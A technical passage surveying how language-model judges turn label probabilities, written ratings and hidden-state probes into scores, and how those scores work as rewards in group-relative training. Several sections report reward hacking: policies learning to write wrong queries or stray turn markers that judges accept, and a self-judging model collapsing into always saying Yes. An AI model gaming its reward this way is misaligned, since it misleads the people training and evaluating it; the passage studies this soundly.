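Repeated sampling averages several written ratings, but with eight draws for each answer, the averages for A and B still tie or come out in the wrong order about 13% of the time. More draws bring the averages closer to 4.2 and 3.8, which the program could have calculated directly from the probabilities. Repeated sampling is therefore mainly useful when a service doesn't provide the probabilities, or when the judge reasons in text before it gives a rating.

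A hidden-state probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The program runs the judge on the question, answer and criterion, takes the vector h that one layer produces at the last token of the prompt, and computes

score = σ(w·h + c)

Labelled examples determine the weights w and the constant c, while the language model stays unchanged.

The log-odds have almost the same form as a linear probe. A typical language model scores each next token by taking the dot product of its final vector h and a fixed vector u for that token, so Δ = (u_Yes − u_No)·h. A token-probability judge therefore uses a direction the model learned for predicting words, while a linear probe learns a new direction for grading, often in an earlier layer. The probe's constant c also corrects a constant label prior, as Platt scaling does. A probe can therefore beat token probabilities because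 it uses better information, or only because it has a better threshold.

### The mean against the mode

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the mean with the mode for GPT-4o and three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using pairs of responses in which the preferred one was known. In the setting closest to rubric grading, the judge rated each response separately from 1 to 9, and the response with the higher rating counted as its choice. A tie earned half a point. The table gives accuracy in percent on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs.

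| Judge | Mode, with reasoning | Mean, with reasoning | Mode, no reasoning | Mean, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 79.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4 | 63.8 | 62.7 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 75.2 |

Across all settings, including direct comparisons of two responses, the mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 cases. Ties explain most of the difference. Without reasoning, Llama's modes tied on 35% of the pairs. The mean favoured the better response in 69% of those ties, so the small differences that the mode discarded contained information about quality.

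A finer scale did not reduce ties between modes. When GPT-4o rated from 1 to 99, its modes tied on 20% of pairs, compared with 17% on the nine-point scale. The finer scale did reduce ties between means rounded to the nearest whole rating, from 16% to 3%.

One policy's answers to the same prompt are probably more alike than the responses in these pairs. If so, the mode would tie more often, but the remaining differences in the mean might also be less reliable.

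*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that two rating distributions can have the same discrete score but different means, as answers A and B do. The mean also loses information, since a judge split evenly between 3 and 5 has the same mean as one that is certain of 4. The theorem doesn't establish whether differences in the mean reflect quality, so the accuracy on tied pairs is the stronger evidence.

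*TrustJudge* measures consistency by the conflict ratio, the share of pairs for which a judge's separate ratings disagree with its direct comparison of the two responses. Its method asks for a rating on a 100-point scale and takes the probability-weighted mean. This lowered the ratio from 23.3% to 14.9% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 28.0% to 22.6% for GPT-4o. Most of the gain came from using probabilities, since a simpler probability-weighted score already reached 15.8% and 23.2%. Some of the gain also follows from the ratio's definition, because two equal ratings count as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner, and means rarely tie.

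The formula in *TrustJudge* needs care if its scores are to be used as rewards. As printed, it applies a softmax to the probabilities, although the accompanying text describes logits. The printed version gives a mean of 51.3 when a judge puts all its probability on 100, and 49.7 when it puts all its probability on 1. This compression would matter mainly under Dr. GRPO.

### How written reasoning sharpens the distribution

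Reasoning before the rating brings the mean and mode of a judge's rating distribution closer together. Wang, Zhang and Choi rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and measured the average standard deviation of each judge's distribution. On RewardBench, reasoning lowered it from 0.103 to 0.039 for GPT-4o and from 0.101 to 0.060 for Llama. The advantage of the mean over the mode also shrank, from 7.1 to 3.1 points for Llama and from 9.2 to 0.3 for Prometheus.

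When a judge reasons before giving a rating, the rating depends on the reasoning it has written. Suppose that 60% of a judge's possible lines of reasoning lead to a 4 and 40% lead to a 5. Once the judge has written one of them, it puts nearly all the probability on the matching rating, so the token probabilities from a single run don't show the 60/40 split. Sampling many runs would show it, and the average rating would be about 4.4.

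*Constitutional AI* clamped its label probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6 because the feedback model's reasoning usually stated its choice outright. This range worked better than 0.2 to 0.8. Without clamping, the trained policy tended towards more extreme responses.

Clamping makes the targets less extreme, but it doesn't recover the lost differences. Probabilities of 0.97 and 0.9999 both become 0.6. This was acceptable for training a preference model on many separate comparisons. If the clamped probability were used directly as the reward, eight responses scored between 0.97 and 0.9999 would all receive 0.6, and their group would provide no training signal.

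A judge's label distribution can be too narrow even without reasoning. In *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe these distributions as often overconfident and concentrated on a few options, whereas human raters often disagree about the same item. They address this by training the judge to match the distribution of human labels, which requires several human ratings for each item.

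Studies disagree on whether reasoning makes a judge better. When Wang, Zhang and Choi used each judge's mean rating, the judges were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. But the smaller judges needed reasoning when naming the better of two responses. Without it, Prometheus's accuracy fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench, a set of human-rated conversations. These tests used models from 2024, with one reasoning prompt per setting and one reasoning trace per judgement.

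In newer models, reasoning may reduce a label prior, as it did for Claude Opus 5 in Huang's tests, while pushing the remaining scores towards the ends of the scale. *TrustJudge*, however, reports a conflict ratio of 58.8% for a Llama model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, compared with 29.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. Wang, Song and colleagues suspect that training focused on mathematics had damaged the model's ability to judge.

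### Written scores that bunch together

A judge that writes its scores can also saturate. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked four judges to reason about solutions to research-level mathematics problems and then rate them from 1 to 10, running each judge 64 times per solution. The two GPT-OSS judges, open models from OpenAI, used a broad part of the scale. The two Qwen3 judges' scores clustered near 10, especially for the larger, 235-billion-parameter model. Both Qwen3 judges gave 53% of the wrong solutions a score above the average for that problem.

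The bunched scores still ranked solutions about as well as the spread-out ones. When a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem were compared, the larger Qwen3 judge's average score was higher for the correct one 69.5% of the time, counting ties as half. The figures for the GPT-OSS judges were 69.0% and 71.4%. Small differences near the top of the scale were therefore informative when averaged over 64 runs, but a single written rating would turn many of them into ties.

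Fewer runs may be enough for some judges. Son and colleagues found that the average of eight runs typically differed from the average of all 64 by no more than 5% of the scale's length, or about half a point on a ten-point scale. An error of that size matters little if a judge's scores range from 2 to 9, but it could hide most of the differences between scores if they all lie between 9 and 10.

### Probes on rubric criteria

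Xie and colleagues compared written verdicts, token probabilities and linear probes in Qwen3 models of four sizes. Their first dataset, PointRubric, has general questions, each with six criteria and four responses written to differ in quality. The second, RaR-Science-Static, has science questions, each with 6 to 11 criteria and two responses, one a reference answer and the other from Qwen3-4B. They used GPT-4o to label whether each response met each criterion and treated these labels as correct.

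The table gives macro-F1 for RaR-Science-Static and accuracy weighted by the importance of each criterion for PointRubric.

| Qwen3 size | RaR-Science: written | Token | Probe | PointRubric: written | Token | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 | 0.370 | 0.582 | 0.802 |
| 1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 | 0.518 | 0.766 | 0.875 |
| 4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 | 0.790 | 0.893 | 0.913 |
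| 8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 | 0.888 | 0.907 | 0.914 |

On the science questions, the probe's lead is very large for small models and much smaller for large ones. At 8B on PointRubric, token probabilities and the probe perform almost equally well, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap.

The 1.7B model's written verdicts were wrong mostly because they accepted criteria that were not met. On 4,518 science criteria, 33.7% of the verdicts were false acceptances and 4.2% were false rejections. Together with the macro-F1 of 0.443, these figures imply that the judge rejected only about one in ten of the criteria that GPT-4o marked as unsatisfied. A judge that accepted everything would have scored barely lower, at about 0.38. For example, one response said only that stars release energy by fusing hydrogen into helium, and the judge accepted it for a criterion that also required an explanation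 of how mass becomes energy.

The probe's errors were more even, with 6.7% false acceptances and 9.0% false rejections. The probe alone was right on 33.0% of the criteria, and the written verdict alone was right on 7.8%.

This comparison favours the probe. Xie and colleagues tuned the probe's threshold on labelled data but cut the token-probability score at zero log-odds. A strong Yes prior can sharply lower macro-F1 even when a judge ranks answers well, as with GPT-3 on film reviews, so poor calibration may explain some of the gap between 0.449 and 0.835. Training on labels also improved the written verdicts. Fine-tuning the 1.7B model on GPT-4o's decisions raised its written score on the science questions from 0.443 to 0.708. On PointRubric, the fine-tuned model scored 0.902, while the probe on the original model scored 0.875.

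The probe may also rely on surface cues. A probe on only the first of the model's 28 layers reached a macro-F1 of 0.738, although one layer can do little to work out whether an answer meets a criterion. The probe may instead have learned which kinds of criteria usually fail, or how reference answers differ from Qwen's. Later layers added information, and scores levelled off at about 0.83 to 0.84 from layer 16 onwards.

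The probe's macro-F1 fell from 0.835 to 0.741 when responses from two other model families, Mistral and OLMo, were added to the test set. The set still included the original responses, so the drop on the new ones alone was larger. The probe agreed with GPT-4o on 84.3% of the original decisions and 74.6% of the combined ones, which implies only about 65% agreement on the new responses. On the combined set, its macro-F1 was still much higher than that of written verdicts (0.394) or token probabilities (0.424). A policy in training also writes answers unlike those the probe was trained on, and those answers keep changing as training continues.

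Another limitation is that the labels come from GPT-4o. In a check of 600 PointRubric decisions, humans agreed with GPT-4o 90.9% of the time on a weighted basis, and most disagreements were about softer qualities such as clarity and completeness. When GPT-5 regraded a separate sample, its decisions matched GPT-4o's with a macro-F1 of 0.853, close to the 8B probe's 0.864. A small model's probe is unlikely to judge science as well as GPT-5, so it probably learned some of GPT-4o's grading tendencies, including its mistakes.

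A probe that is highly accurate on fixed answers can still produce rewards that vary too little to be useful. In later training runs, the 8B probe gave almost the same reward to every answer in a group.

### A comparison that does not depend on the threshold

*Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) avoids two of these problems. It uses mathematics problems with known answers, so no other model has to supply the labels. It also measures AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Adding a constant to every log-odds value does not change AUROC, so a label prior cannot lower it.

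Three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters solved problems from GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition problems), then judged their own answers. The experimenters measured the probability of "YES" relative to "NO" and trained a small neural network on the outputs of 32 attention heads at the same position. This probe is nonlinear, unlike Xie and colleagues' main probe.

| Model and test data | Token probability | Probe trained on the same dataset | Probe trained on the other dataset |
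|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.808 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.808 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.819 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 0.848 | 0.888 | 0.763 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.697 | 0.813 | 0.757 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.696 | 0.865 | 0.595 |

When trained on data from the same dataset, the probe did better in five of the six cases, by 0.030 to 0.169. The difference in the sixth was too small to distinguish from chance. These results are good evidence that the probe's advantage comes from information in the activations that the label probabilities lack, and not only from a better threshold.

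Probes trained on one dataset and tested on the other lost this advantage, doing worse than token probabilities in five of six cases. The models' numerical precision and maximum answer length also differed between the two datasets, so the change of problems may not be the only cause. Xie and colleagues found a milder loss when they tested a probe trained on science criteria on medical ones. It scored 0.718, compared with 0.782 for a probe trained on medical criteria.

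Simple properties of the text predicted errors surprisingly well. Gulati and Wunder trained a classifier on seven of them, including length and the number of digits. When they trained it on GSM8K and tested it on Llama's MATH answers, it had a higher AUROC (0.771) than either the token probability or the transferred probe did. If a reward relied on cues like these, a policy could raise its score by changing the length or format of its answers.

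A high AUROC also may not predict how useful a readout is in group-relative training. Each problem had only one answer, so a readout could score well by recognising hard problems. All the answers in a GRPO group address the same problem, so recognising hard problems contributes nothing to the advantages. Xie and colleagues ran a closer test by ranking pairs of responses to the same question. The 1.7B probe agreed with GPT-4o on 92.4% of PointRubric pairs and 88.8% of science pairs. But these responses came from different sources or had deliberately different quality, so a policy's own samples would be harder to rank.

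### When the first token and the text disagree

The label probabilities at one position may not match the verdict the model would write, although token-probability scoring relies on that match. If most of the probability is on other openings, the ratio of the label probabilities describes a reply the model would rarely give. The first word can also be misleading, since a reply that begins "No problems found" is favourable and one that begins "Yes, but" may end in a rejection.

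In Xie and colleagues' results on PointRubric, the 1.7B model's token probabilities matched GPT-4o on 76.6% of the weighted criteria and its written verdicts matched on 51.8%, so the two readouts must have differed on at least 24.8%. The prompts also differed, since one asked for Yes or No and the other for a 1 or 0 in a box, so the first token is not necessarily the cause. Unreadable replies also contribute to the disagreement. On the science questions, the program could not parse about 3% of the 1.7B model's written verdicts as either an acceptance or a rejection.

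A token-probability judge never has a parsing failure, because the program can always compute a ratio of label probabilities, so a mismatch with the written verdict is harder to notice. Developers can compare the two readouts on a sample of answers, using the same prompt, and check the labels' total probability. They should also include variants such as "YES" and "Yes", as Gulati and Wunder do by adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that express each verdict. If the judge reasons first, the program has to read the label probabilities after the reasoning.

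### Cost and access

Token probabilities and probes need one pass through the model for each criterion and no generated text. Reasoning takes far more computation, since Son and colleagues' judges generated between about 2,900 and 12,200 tokens per run on average. Eight runs of the larger Qwen3 judge would take about 97,000 tokens to score one answer, even without scoring each criterion separately.

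Even short written verdicts take longer than probe scores. In Xie and colleagues' setup, a probe on a 1.7B model took 0.08 seconds per criterion, while an 8B judge with written verdicts took 1.28 seconds. The judge has 4.7 times as many parameters, so writing the verdict explains only part of the 16-fold difference. The probe needs labels for training, but GPT-4o's labels for the main science probe cost about $12, and a probe trained on only 100 questions reached a macro-F1 of 0.805.

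The choice of method often depends on access to the model. Written verdicts work with any model, while probes require its internal activations, which in practice means an open model. Token probabilities fall in between, because some services return them only for the most likely tokens. Chen and colleagues could get only the top five from OpenAI's service, which they considered sufficient because the other probabilities were usually below one in a million. The top five are enough for a mean rating, but not for log-odds, which differ by about 4.6 between a "No" probability of 10⁻⁶ and one of 10⁻⁸.

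For a judge that does not reason first, the log-odds of Yes and No or the mean rating are the best default. They preserve small differences, take almost no extra compute and need no labels. A probe is worth adding when the developer has reliable labels for answers like those the policy is currently writing, and can replace them as the policy changes. If the judge has to reason to grade accurately, averaging several runs is the only one of these readouts that captures the uncertainty between different lines of reasoning. The compute needed for those runs limits how many answers and criteria the judge can score.

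## Training runs that change only the judge

A readout that ranks fixed answers well can still train a policy badly. The direct way to test this is to train the same policy several times with the same prompts, optimiser and number of steps, changing only the reward. A separate grader then scores the resulting policies. Researchers published several such comparisons in 2025 and 2026. In some, the judge saturated or favoured one label, but none changed only the judge's label prior, so their evidence about label bias is indirect.

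### A judge that scored every answer near 1

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 1,600 science prompts, with four answers per group. Each run used a different judge to score the rubric criteria. After 800 steps, GPT-4o graded each policy's answers to 100 held-out prompts.

| Judge used for the reward | Policy's rubric score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 0.232 | 0.170 to 0.301 |
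| 0.6B probe | 0.562 | 0.490 to 0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.643 | 0.573 to 0.708 |
| 4B probe | 0.588 | 0.514 to 0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.506 | 0.432 to 0.575 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.594 | 0.523 to 0.662 |

The 8B probe was the most accurate of the four probes on fixed answers but produced the weakest policy. To find out why, Xie and colleagues examined eight groups saved at step 800 for each judge.

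| Judge | Mean reward | Within-group spread | Groups with all four rewards above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B probe | 0.911 | 0.032 | 1 of 8 |
| 8B probe | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 8 of 8 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.706 | 0.102 | 1 of 8 |

They suggest that the 8B probe's saturated rewards left GRPO little to learn from. This fits the results, but the mechanism may be slightly different. With standard GRPO and ε = 0.0001, a group with a reward spread of 0.0005 still has 69% of the usual sum of squared advantages. The updates would have been nearly full-sized, but based on reward differences so small that irrelevant details could determine how the answers ranked.

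Training may also have caused the saturation. All the groups come from the end of the run, after the policy had 800 steps to find answers that the probe scores highly. One of its answers, which GPT-4o scored at 0, repeated stray text that normally marks the start of an assistant's turn. The probe must have provided a useful signal earlier, since the policy's score more than doubled, from 0.232 to 0.506.

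A larger spread did not always go with a better policy. The written verdicts had three times the spread of the 1.7B probe, but the policy trained on them scored lower. The two intervals overlap too much to be sure of that order. The gap between the policies trained on the 1.7B and 8B probes is clearer, at about 2.7 standard errors even if the two sets of scores are treated as independent. That figure accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of test prompts. Each judge had a single training run, so another random seed could change the ranking.

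These runs provide evidence about saturation but little about label priors, because a probe does not use the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", and Xie and colleagues never used their token-probability judge as a reward. The 8B probe may have saturated because it overfitted. Xie and colleagues fitted the 1.7B reward probe on 3,766 criterion labels. If the 8B probe had the same labels, it had more weights than examples, because Qwen3-8B's hidden state has 4,096 components. A linear probe can then separate its training examples almost perfectly and produce extreme probabilities. They chose the probe's checkpoint by its loss on separate responses, which should have limited overfitting.

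The best policy, trained with the 1.7B probe, improved according to a human annotator as well as GPT-4o. In a blind comparison on 100 prompts, the annotator, who was on the research team, preferred the trained policy's answers 72 times and the untrained model's 6 times.

### A prompted judge that added nothing

Han and colleagues also compared rewards for TraceLift on coding tasks, where the policy writes a plan and the second model turns it into code. In one run, the quality score came from a reward model they trained on sound and deliberately flawed reasoning. In another, it came from the prompted Qwen model whose scores were nearly all 1.0. A third run used only the test results.

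| Source of the reward | Coding tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Tests, with the trained reward model | 54.9% |
| Tests, with the prompted judge | 51.5% |
| Tests only | 52.3% |

A judge with a constant score cannot affect how TraceLift ranks the plans, so the second run should have ended up close to the third, and it did. The policies from these two runs differed by about nine solved tasks out of 1,228 across the four benchmarks. The policy trained with the reward model solved about 41 more tasks than the one trained with the prompted judge.

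Saturation may not explain that whole gap. The trained reward model had also learned to recognise flawed plans. On held-out mathematics problems, it scored the sound reasoning above the flawed version in 99% of pairs. A prompted judge that used its whole scale but could not recognise these flaws might have been no more useful than the saturated one.

A varied score is not enough either. In another run, Han and colleagues added the trained model's score directly to the test result, without multiplying it by the uplift. The policy solved 51.6% of the tasks, slightly fewer than with tests alone. A plan could read well without helping the second model write working code.

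### Four rewards from the same log-odds

The experiment closest to the earlier derivation is a pilot in *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026). Its judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, predicts whether it wrote a given answer, with the labels "1" for yes and "0" for no. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, wrote all the answers and earns a higher reward when the judge answers "1". This works as a quality signal because the judge labels correct answers "1" more often than wrong ones. On 83% of the mathematics prompts with both correct and wrong answers, the correct ones had the higher average reward.

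The experimenters converted the judge's label probabilities into four different rewards and trained the same policy with each, using GRPO with division by the standard deviation. The table gives the accuracy gain in percentage points on about 300 validation problems each from GSM8K (school mathematics) and KodCode (programming).

| Reward | GSM8K | KodCode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, log p | +21.0 | +5.7 | +13.3 |
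| Log-odds | +15.0 | +3.7 | +9.3 |
| Probability, p | +17.7 | +0.3 | +9.0 |
| Hard verdict | +11.7 | +3.0 | +7.3 |

Here p is the probability of "1" after rescaling the two labels' probabilities to sum to one, so probability on other tokens does not distort log p.

The hard verdict ranked last, as the derivation would suggest, but the log-odds did not rank first. The derivation favours the log-odds because a label prior cancels exactly, but this pilot was a weak test of that advantage. At the start of the main runs with the same seed, the average p was 0.39 on GSM8K and 0.42 on KodCode, so neither label dominated.

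Without a strong prior, the rewards differ mainly in how they space the answers. Suppose four answers have p = 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.999. Their GRPO advantages are:

| Reward | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log p | −1.66 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Log-odds | −1.16 | −0.51 | 0.14 | 1.54 |

With log-odds, the step from 0.9 to 0.999 counts for more than the step from 0.1 to 0.9. If the judge's most extreme scores are unreliable, log-odds gives too much weight to one answer. Log p treats the two best answers almost alike and mainly discourages the worst. That may be why log p did better, but the pilot does not test this.

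The ranking is also uncertain. The standard error of each mean gain is about two points. If the errors are treated as independent, log p leads the log-odds by about 1.5 standard errors and the hard verdict by about 2.2. Each reward had one run of 374 updates, and the table reports the better of two checkpoints. Later runs with the winning reward had a standard deviation across seeds of 1.6 points on GSM8K and 1.8 on KodCode.

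### Hard and soft rewards at a larger scale

Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared hard verdicts with probabilities on far more data in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B as the policy on 30,000 questions, either from school mathematics or from college exams in at least 48 subjects. The judge checked whether the policy's final line matched a reference answer. They used two judges, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and a 7B model trained on its verdicts. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

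| Algorithm and judge | Maths, hard | Maths, soft | Exams, hard | Exams, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, 72B | 62.7 | 62.3 | 26.6 | 30.3 |
| REINFORCE, 7B | 62.5 | 62.2 | 27.3 | 31.2 |
| REINFORCE++, 72B | 61.6 | 61.2 | 30.3 | 28.8 |
| REINFORCE++, 7B | 62.0 | 61.3 | 29.1 | 29.0 |
| RLOO, 72B | 61.6 | 62.4 | 28.4 | 30.6 |
| RLOO, 7B | 63.0 | 62.9 | 28.1 | 30.0 |

The choice between soft and hard rewards hardly mattered on mathematics. Su and colleagues think the judges were so confident about whether two mathematical answers match that their soft scores were already nearly binary. On the exam questions, soft rewards raised scores by 1.9 to 3.9 points with two of the algorithms but lowered them by up to 1.5 with REINFORCE++. With 6,000 test questions, sampling error in the test set is about half a point per score, but differences between training runs could be larger.

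These runs normalised the rewards over the whole batch instead of within each group. With REINFORCE, a prompt on which every answer scores 1 still produces an update, because 1 is above the batch average. Batch normalisation also does not remove a label prior that varies by subject. If the judge is biased towards Yes on medical questions, the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever it wrote about medicine.

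The RLOO results are more relevant to group-relative training. RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt, which gives the Dr. GRPO advantage multiplied by a constant. With RLOO, soft rewards were about two points better on the exam questions for both judges. These judges still differ from an ordinary rubric judge because they see a reference answer, which makes their task easier and probably makes a label preference less likely to decide the verdict.

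### Judges that lean towards one label

After the pilot, *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* used log p for its main runs, with three seeds on each of four datasets. On CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the judge rarely claimed an answer. Its average p was only 0.18 at the start of training and 0.22 at the end. The policy's accuracy still rose from 57.9% to 70.3%.

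This agrees with the derivation, in which log P(Yes) keeps most of its spread under a No prior. But the experimenters tried no other reward on this dataset, so the result does not show that log p was necessary. An average p of 0.18 is also far from saturation, and GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation would have enlarged the differences between plain probabilities too.

It is uncertain whether the judge had a label prior, because the policy wrote every answer in training and "0" was therefore always the correct label. A preliminary test in which the judge also read its own answers gives better evidence. The judge gave its own answers an average p of only 0.35, so it did lean towards "0" on this dataset.

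A second judge leaned the other way. GPT-5 Mini does not reveal its label probabilities, so the experimenters asked it for ten verdicts per answer and used

reward = log((m + 1) / 12)

where m is the number of verdicts that claimed the answer. On CommonsenseQA, it claimed 70% of the answers at the start of training. The policy gained 13.3 points, compared with 14.9 for the DeepSeek run with the same seed. Opposite leanings therefore went with similar gains. These were different models with different readouts, however, so the comparison does not isolate the leaning.

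On GSM8K, GPT-5 Mini judged 85% of the answers favourably from the start, and the policy's accuracy fell from 55.7% to 33.1%. Part of this fall occurred because the policy began to write its final answers in LaTeX, which the evaluation program did not accept. The judge's bias towards favourable verdicts may also have contributed, because it left little room for better answers to score higher. If four equally good answers each receive ten verdicts, and each verdict has an 85% chance of being favourable, an answer's share of favourable verdicts has a standard deviation of 0.11 from sampling alone. GRPO would turn those random differences into full-sized advantages, and the reward would not discourage a drift in format.

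The main runs also suggest that dead groups can be less harmful than we might expect from their number. With log p, at most 1.1% of groups had four equal rewards. When a program checked the answers instead, 74% to 93% of groups did, depending on the dataset.

| Dataset | Untrained | Log p from the judge | Program that checks answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 57.9 | 70.3 | 69.0 |
| GSM8K | 55.7 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
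| KodCode | 38.8 | 44.3 | 47.0 |
| Spider (database queries) | 47.9 | 59.8 | 59.0 |

The checking program trained the better policy on mathematics and programming, even though most of its groups were dead. A few groups with accurate rewards were at least as useful as many groups with noisier rewards. The judge's scores did carry some information about failed programs, all of which the checking program scored the same. In pairs of failed programs, the judge gave the higher reward to the one that passed more individual tests 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

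The policy's reward could also rise faster than its accuracy. On Spider, the average p of wrong queries rose from 0.36–0.40 on the first pass through the questions to 0.47–0.49 on the second, while the average for correct queries stayed near 0.95. The policy had partly learned to write wrong queries that the judge would accept.

### Calibrated judges with a floor and a ceiling

A policy's gain from training with a judge is easier to interpret alongside its gains from a meaningless reward and a perfect one. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) include both in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 5,584 mathematics problems for 100 steps, using the Dr. GRPO loss and eight answers per group. Random rewards of 0 or 1 provided the floor, and rewards based on the answer key provided the ceiling.

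Agnihotri and Kapoor compared two judges built on the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with the same prompt. The softmax judge is an ordinary token-probability judge that reads the probabilities of the option letters. The decision model has additional training and a separate output layer that assigns probabilities to the options. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for FuturixAI, which built the decision model.

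| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 | Gain over the untrained policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2% | |
| Random | 72.8% | +0.65 |
| Softmax judge | 75.5% | +3.35 |
| Decision model | 76.8% | +4.65 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | +4.75 |

Training with either judge improved the policy significantly, while training with the random reward did not. The policy trained with the decision model scored 1.30 points higher than the one trained with the softmax judge, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.16, 95% interval from −0.50 to 3.10), and Agnihotri and Kapoor do not claim that the decision model trains a better policy. Halfway through training, the policy trained with the softmax judge was ahead, 74.8% to 73.9%. Each reward was used in only one training run, and two evaluations of the same checkpoint differed by almost a point.

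The softmax judge's result matters more for label bias. Training with this judge, an ordinary token-probability judge without access to the answers, achieved about 70% of the gain from training with the answer key. But Agnihotri and Kapoor had already corrected both judges' biases. They averaged each judge's probabilities over both option orders, then applied Platt scaling with constants from 1,024 labelled responses by other models. They didn't run training with an uncorrected judge, so we don't know how much these corrections contributed.

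With these constants, scaling lowered a score of 0.75 to 0.5 for the softmax judge and a score of 0.63 to 0.5 for the decision model. Both judges therefore accepted answers too readily on the calibration data. Only 36% of the responses in that data were correct, so the shift partly reflects how hard the problems were for the models that answered them.

Both corrected judges became too strict during training, where the policy was usually right. The softmax judge's average reward was 0.09 to 0.13 below the policy's true accuracy, and the decision model's was 0.04 to 0.06 below. In another run, Agnihotri and Kapoor used only 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed, and the decision model was too lenient. Its average probability was 0.28 when 17% of the answers were correct. The same two constants produced both errors, as expected when a judge is calibrated at one success rate and used in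 training at another.

The decision model was also better calibrated and better at ranking correct answers first, but these advantages barely affected the policy. Its expected calibration error on the policy's own answers was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the softmax judge. In groups with one correct answer, it gave that answer the highest reward 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the softmax judge. One reason the policy changed so little is that in 57% of the groups, the eight answers were all right or all wrong, so better ranking of right over wrong could not help.

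Agnihotri and Kapoor tried to use such groups on the hard problems. They asked the decision model where each failed solution first went wrong and gave partial credit for the steps before that point. After 50 training steps, accuracy on MATH500 was 75.7% with this credit added to the answer key and 75.3% with the answer key alone, a difference that was not significant. Training with a reward from the decision model alone reached 74.1%.

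*RLPR* (2025) corrects for bias differently. Its reward is the probability that the policy assigns to a reference answer after writing its reasoning, minus the probability of the same answer without any reasoning, clipped to between 0 and 1. The subtracted value is the same for every attempt at a prompt, so in group-relative training, subtracting the group mean would cancel it anyway. Only the clipping changes how the attempts compare, and it can create ties by setting several negative values to zero. The method also drops prompts whose rewards have a low standard deviation. This avoids training on tiny differences, but it also discards prompts where the answers differed and the reward failed to separate them.

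### A label preference that grows during training

All the judges so far stayed fixed while the policy changed. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the judge changes too. They trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere, to follow instructions such as length limits and required keywords. For each prompt, another model wrote a checklist, and the judge gave a written Yes or No for each item. They measured the results on IFEval, a benchmark whose instructions a program can check exactly.

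They first compared fixed judges that used the same checklists. The policy initially scored 73.9%. After 200 steps, it scored 73.8% with a copy of the initial policy as the judge, 82.4% with GPT-OSS-20B, and 84.0% with GPT-OSS-120B. Even the two better judges were lenient: in a separate test with the true instructions as checklist items, GPT-OSS-20B accepted 28% of the violated instructions and GPT-OSS-120B accepted 29%. The policy still improved greatly with these judges, presumably because they accepted satisfied instructions far more often, at 87% and 86%.

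Dash and colleagues then used one set of weights for both roles, so each update to the policy also changed the judge. The IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 steps. They call this failure always-yes collapse, in which the model raises its measured reward by accepting more answers without writing better ones. In terms of the earlier derivation, the label prior b rises during training until nearly every verdict is Yes and the groups provide no reward signal.

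With a fixed copy of the initial policy as the judge, the trained policy neither improved nor deteriorated over 200 steps. This judge was as weak as the changing judge was at the start, which suggests that the damage in the other run came from changes in the judge rather than its initial quality. However, the two runs also differed in length.

Group-relative training on the answers alone would not directly reward a higher Yes-rate, because an increase shared by the whole group cancels out. The pressure towards Yes probably came from training the judge's verdicts and the answers on the same reward. Most of the harm must have occurred before the groups lost their reward signal.

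To prevent the collapse, Dash and colleagues trained the judge on labelled examples and penalised Yes votes on answers that had failed part of their checklist. After 100 steps, the score was 74.8% with a strong penalty and 75.6% with a penalty one-fifth as strong, so pushing the judge too hard towards No may also be harmful. Adding the policy's recent answers to the judge's training data raised the score to 76.3%, and taking eight votes per item instead of three raised it to 77.0%. These runs were a quarter as long as the one that collapsed, so they do not rule out a later collapse. The policies from these runs all scored well below those trained with a separate, stronger judge.

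### The missing experiment

None of these studies changed the label prior directly. Xie and colleagues replaced an 8B probe with a 1.7B probe, which changed the probe's accuracy, its spread and the errors a policy could exploit. Han and colleagues replaced a trained reward model with a prompted one, and Agnihotri and Kapoor corrected both of their judges. In Soft-SVeRL, the judge's preference for Yes changed, but so did the rest of the judge.

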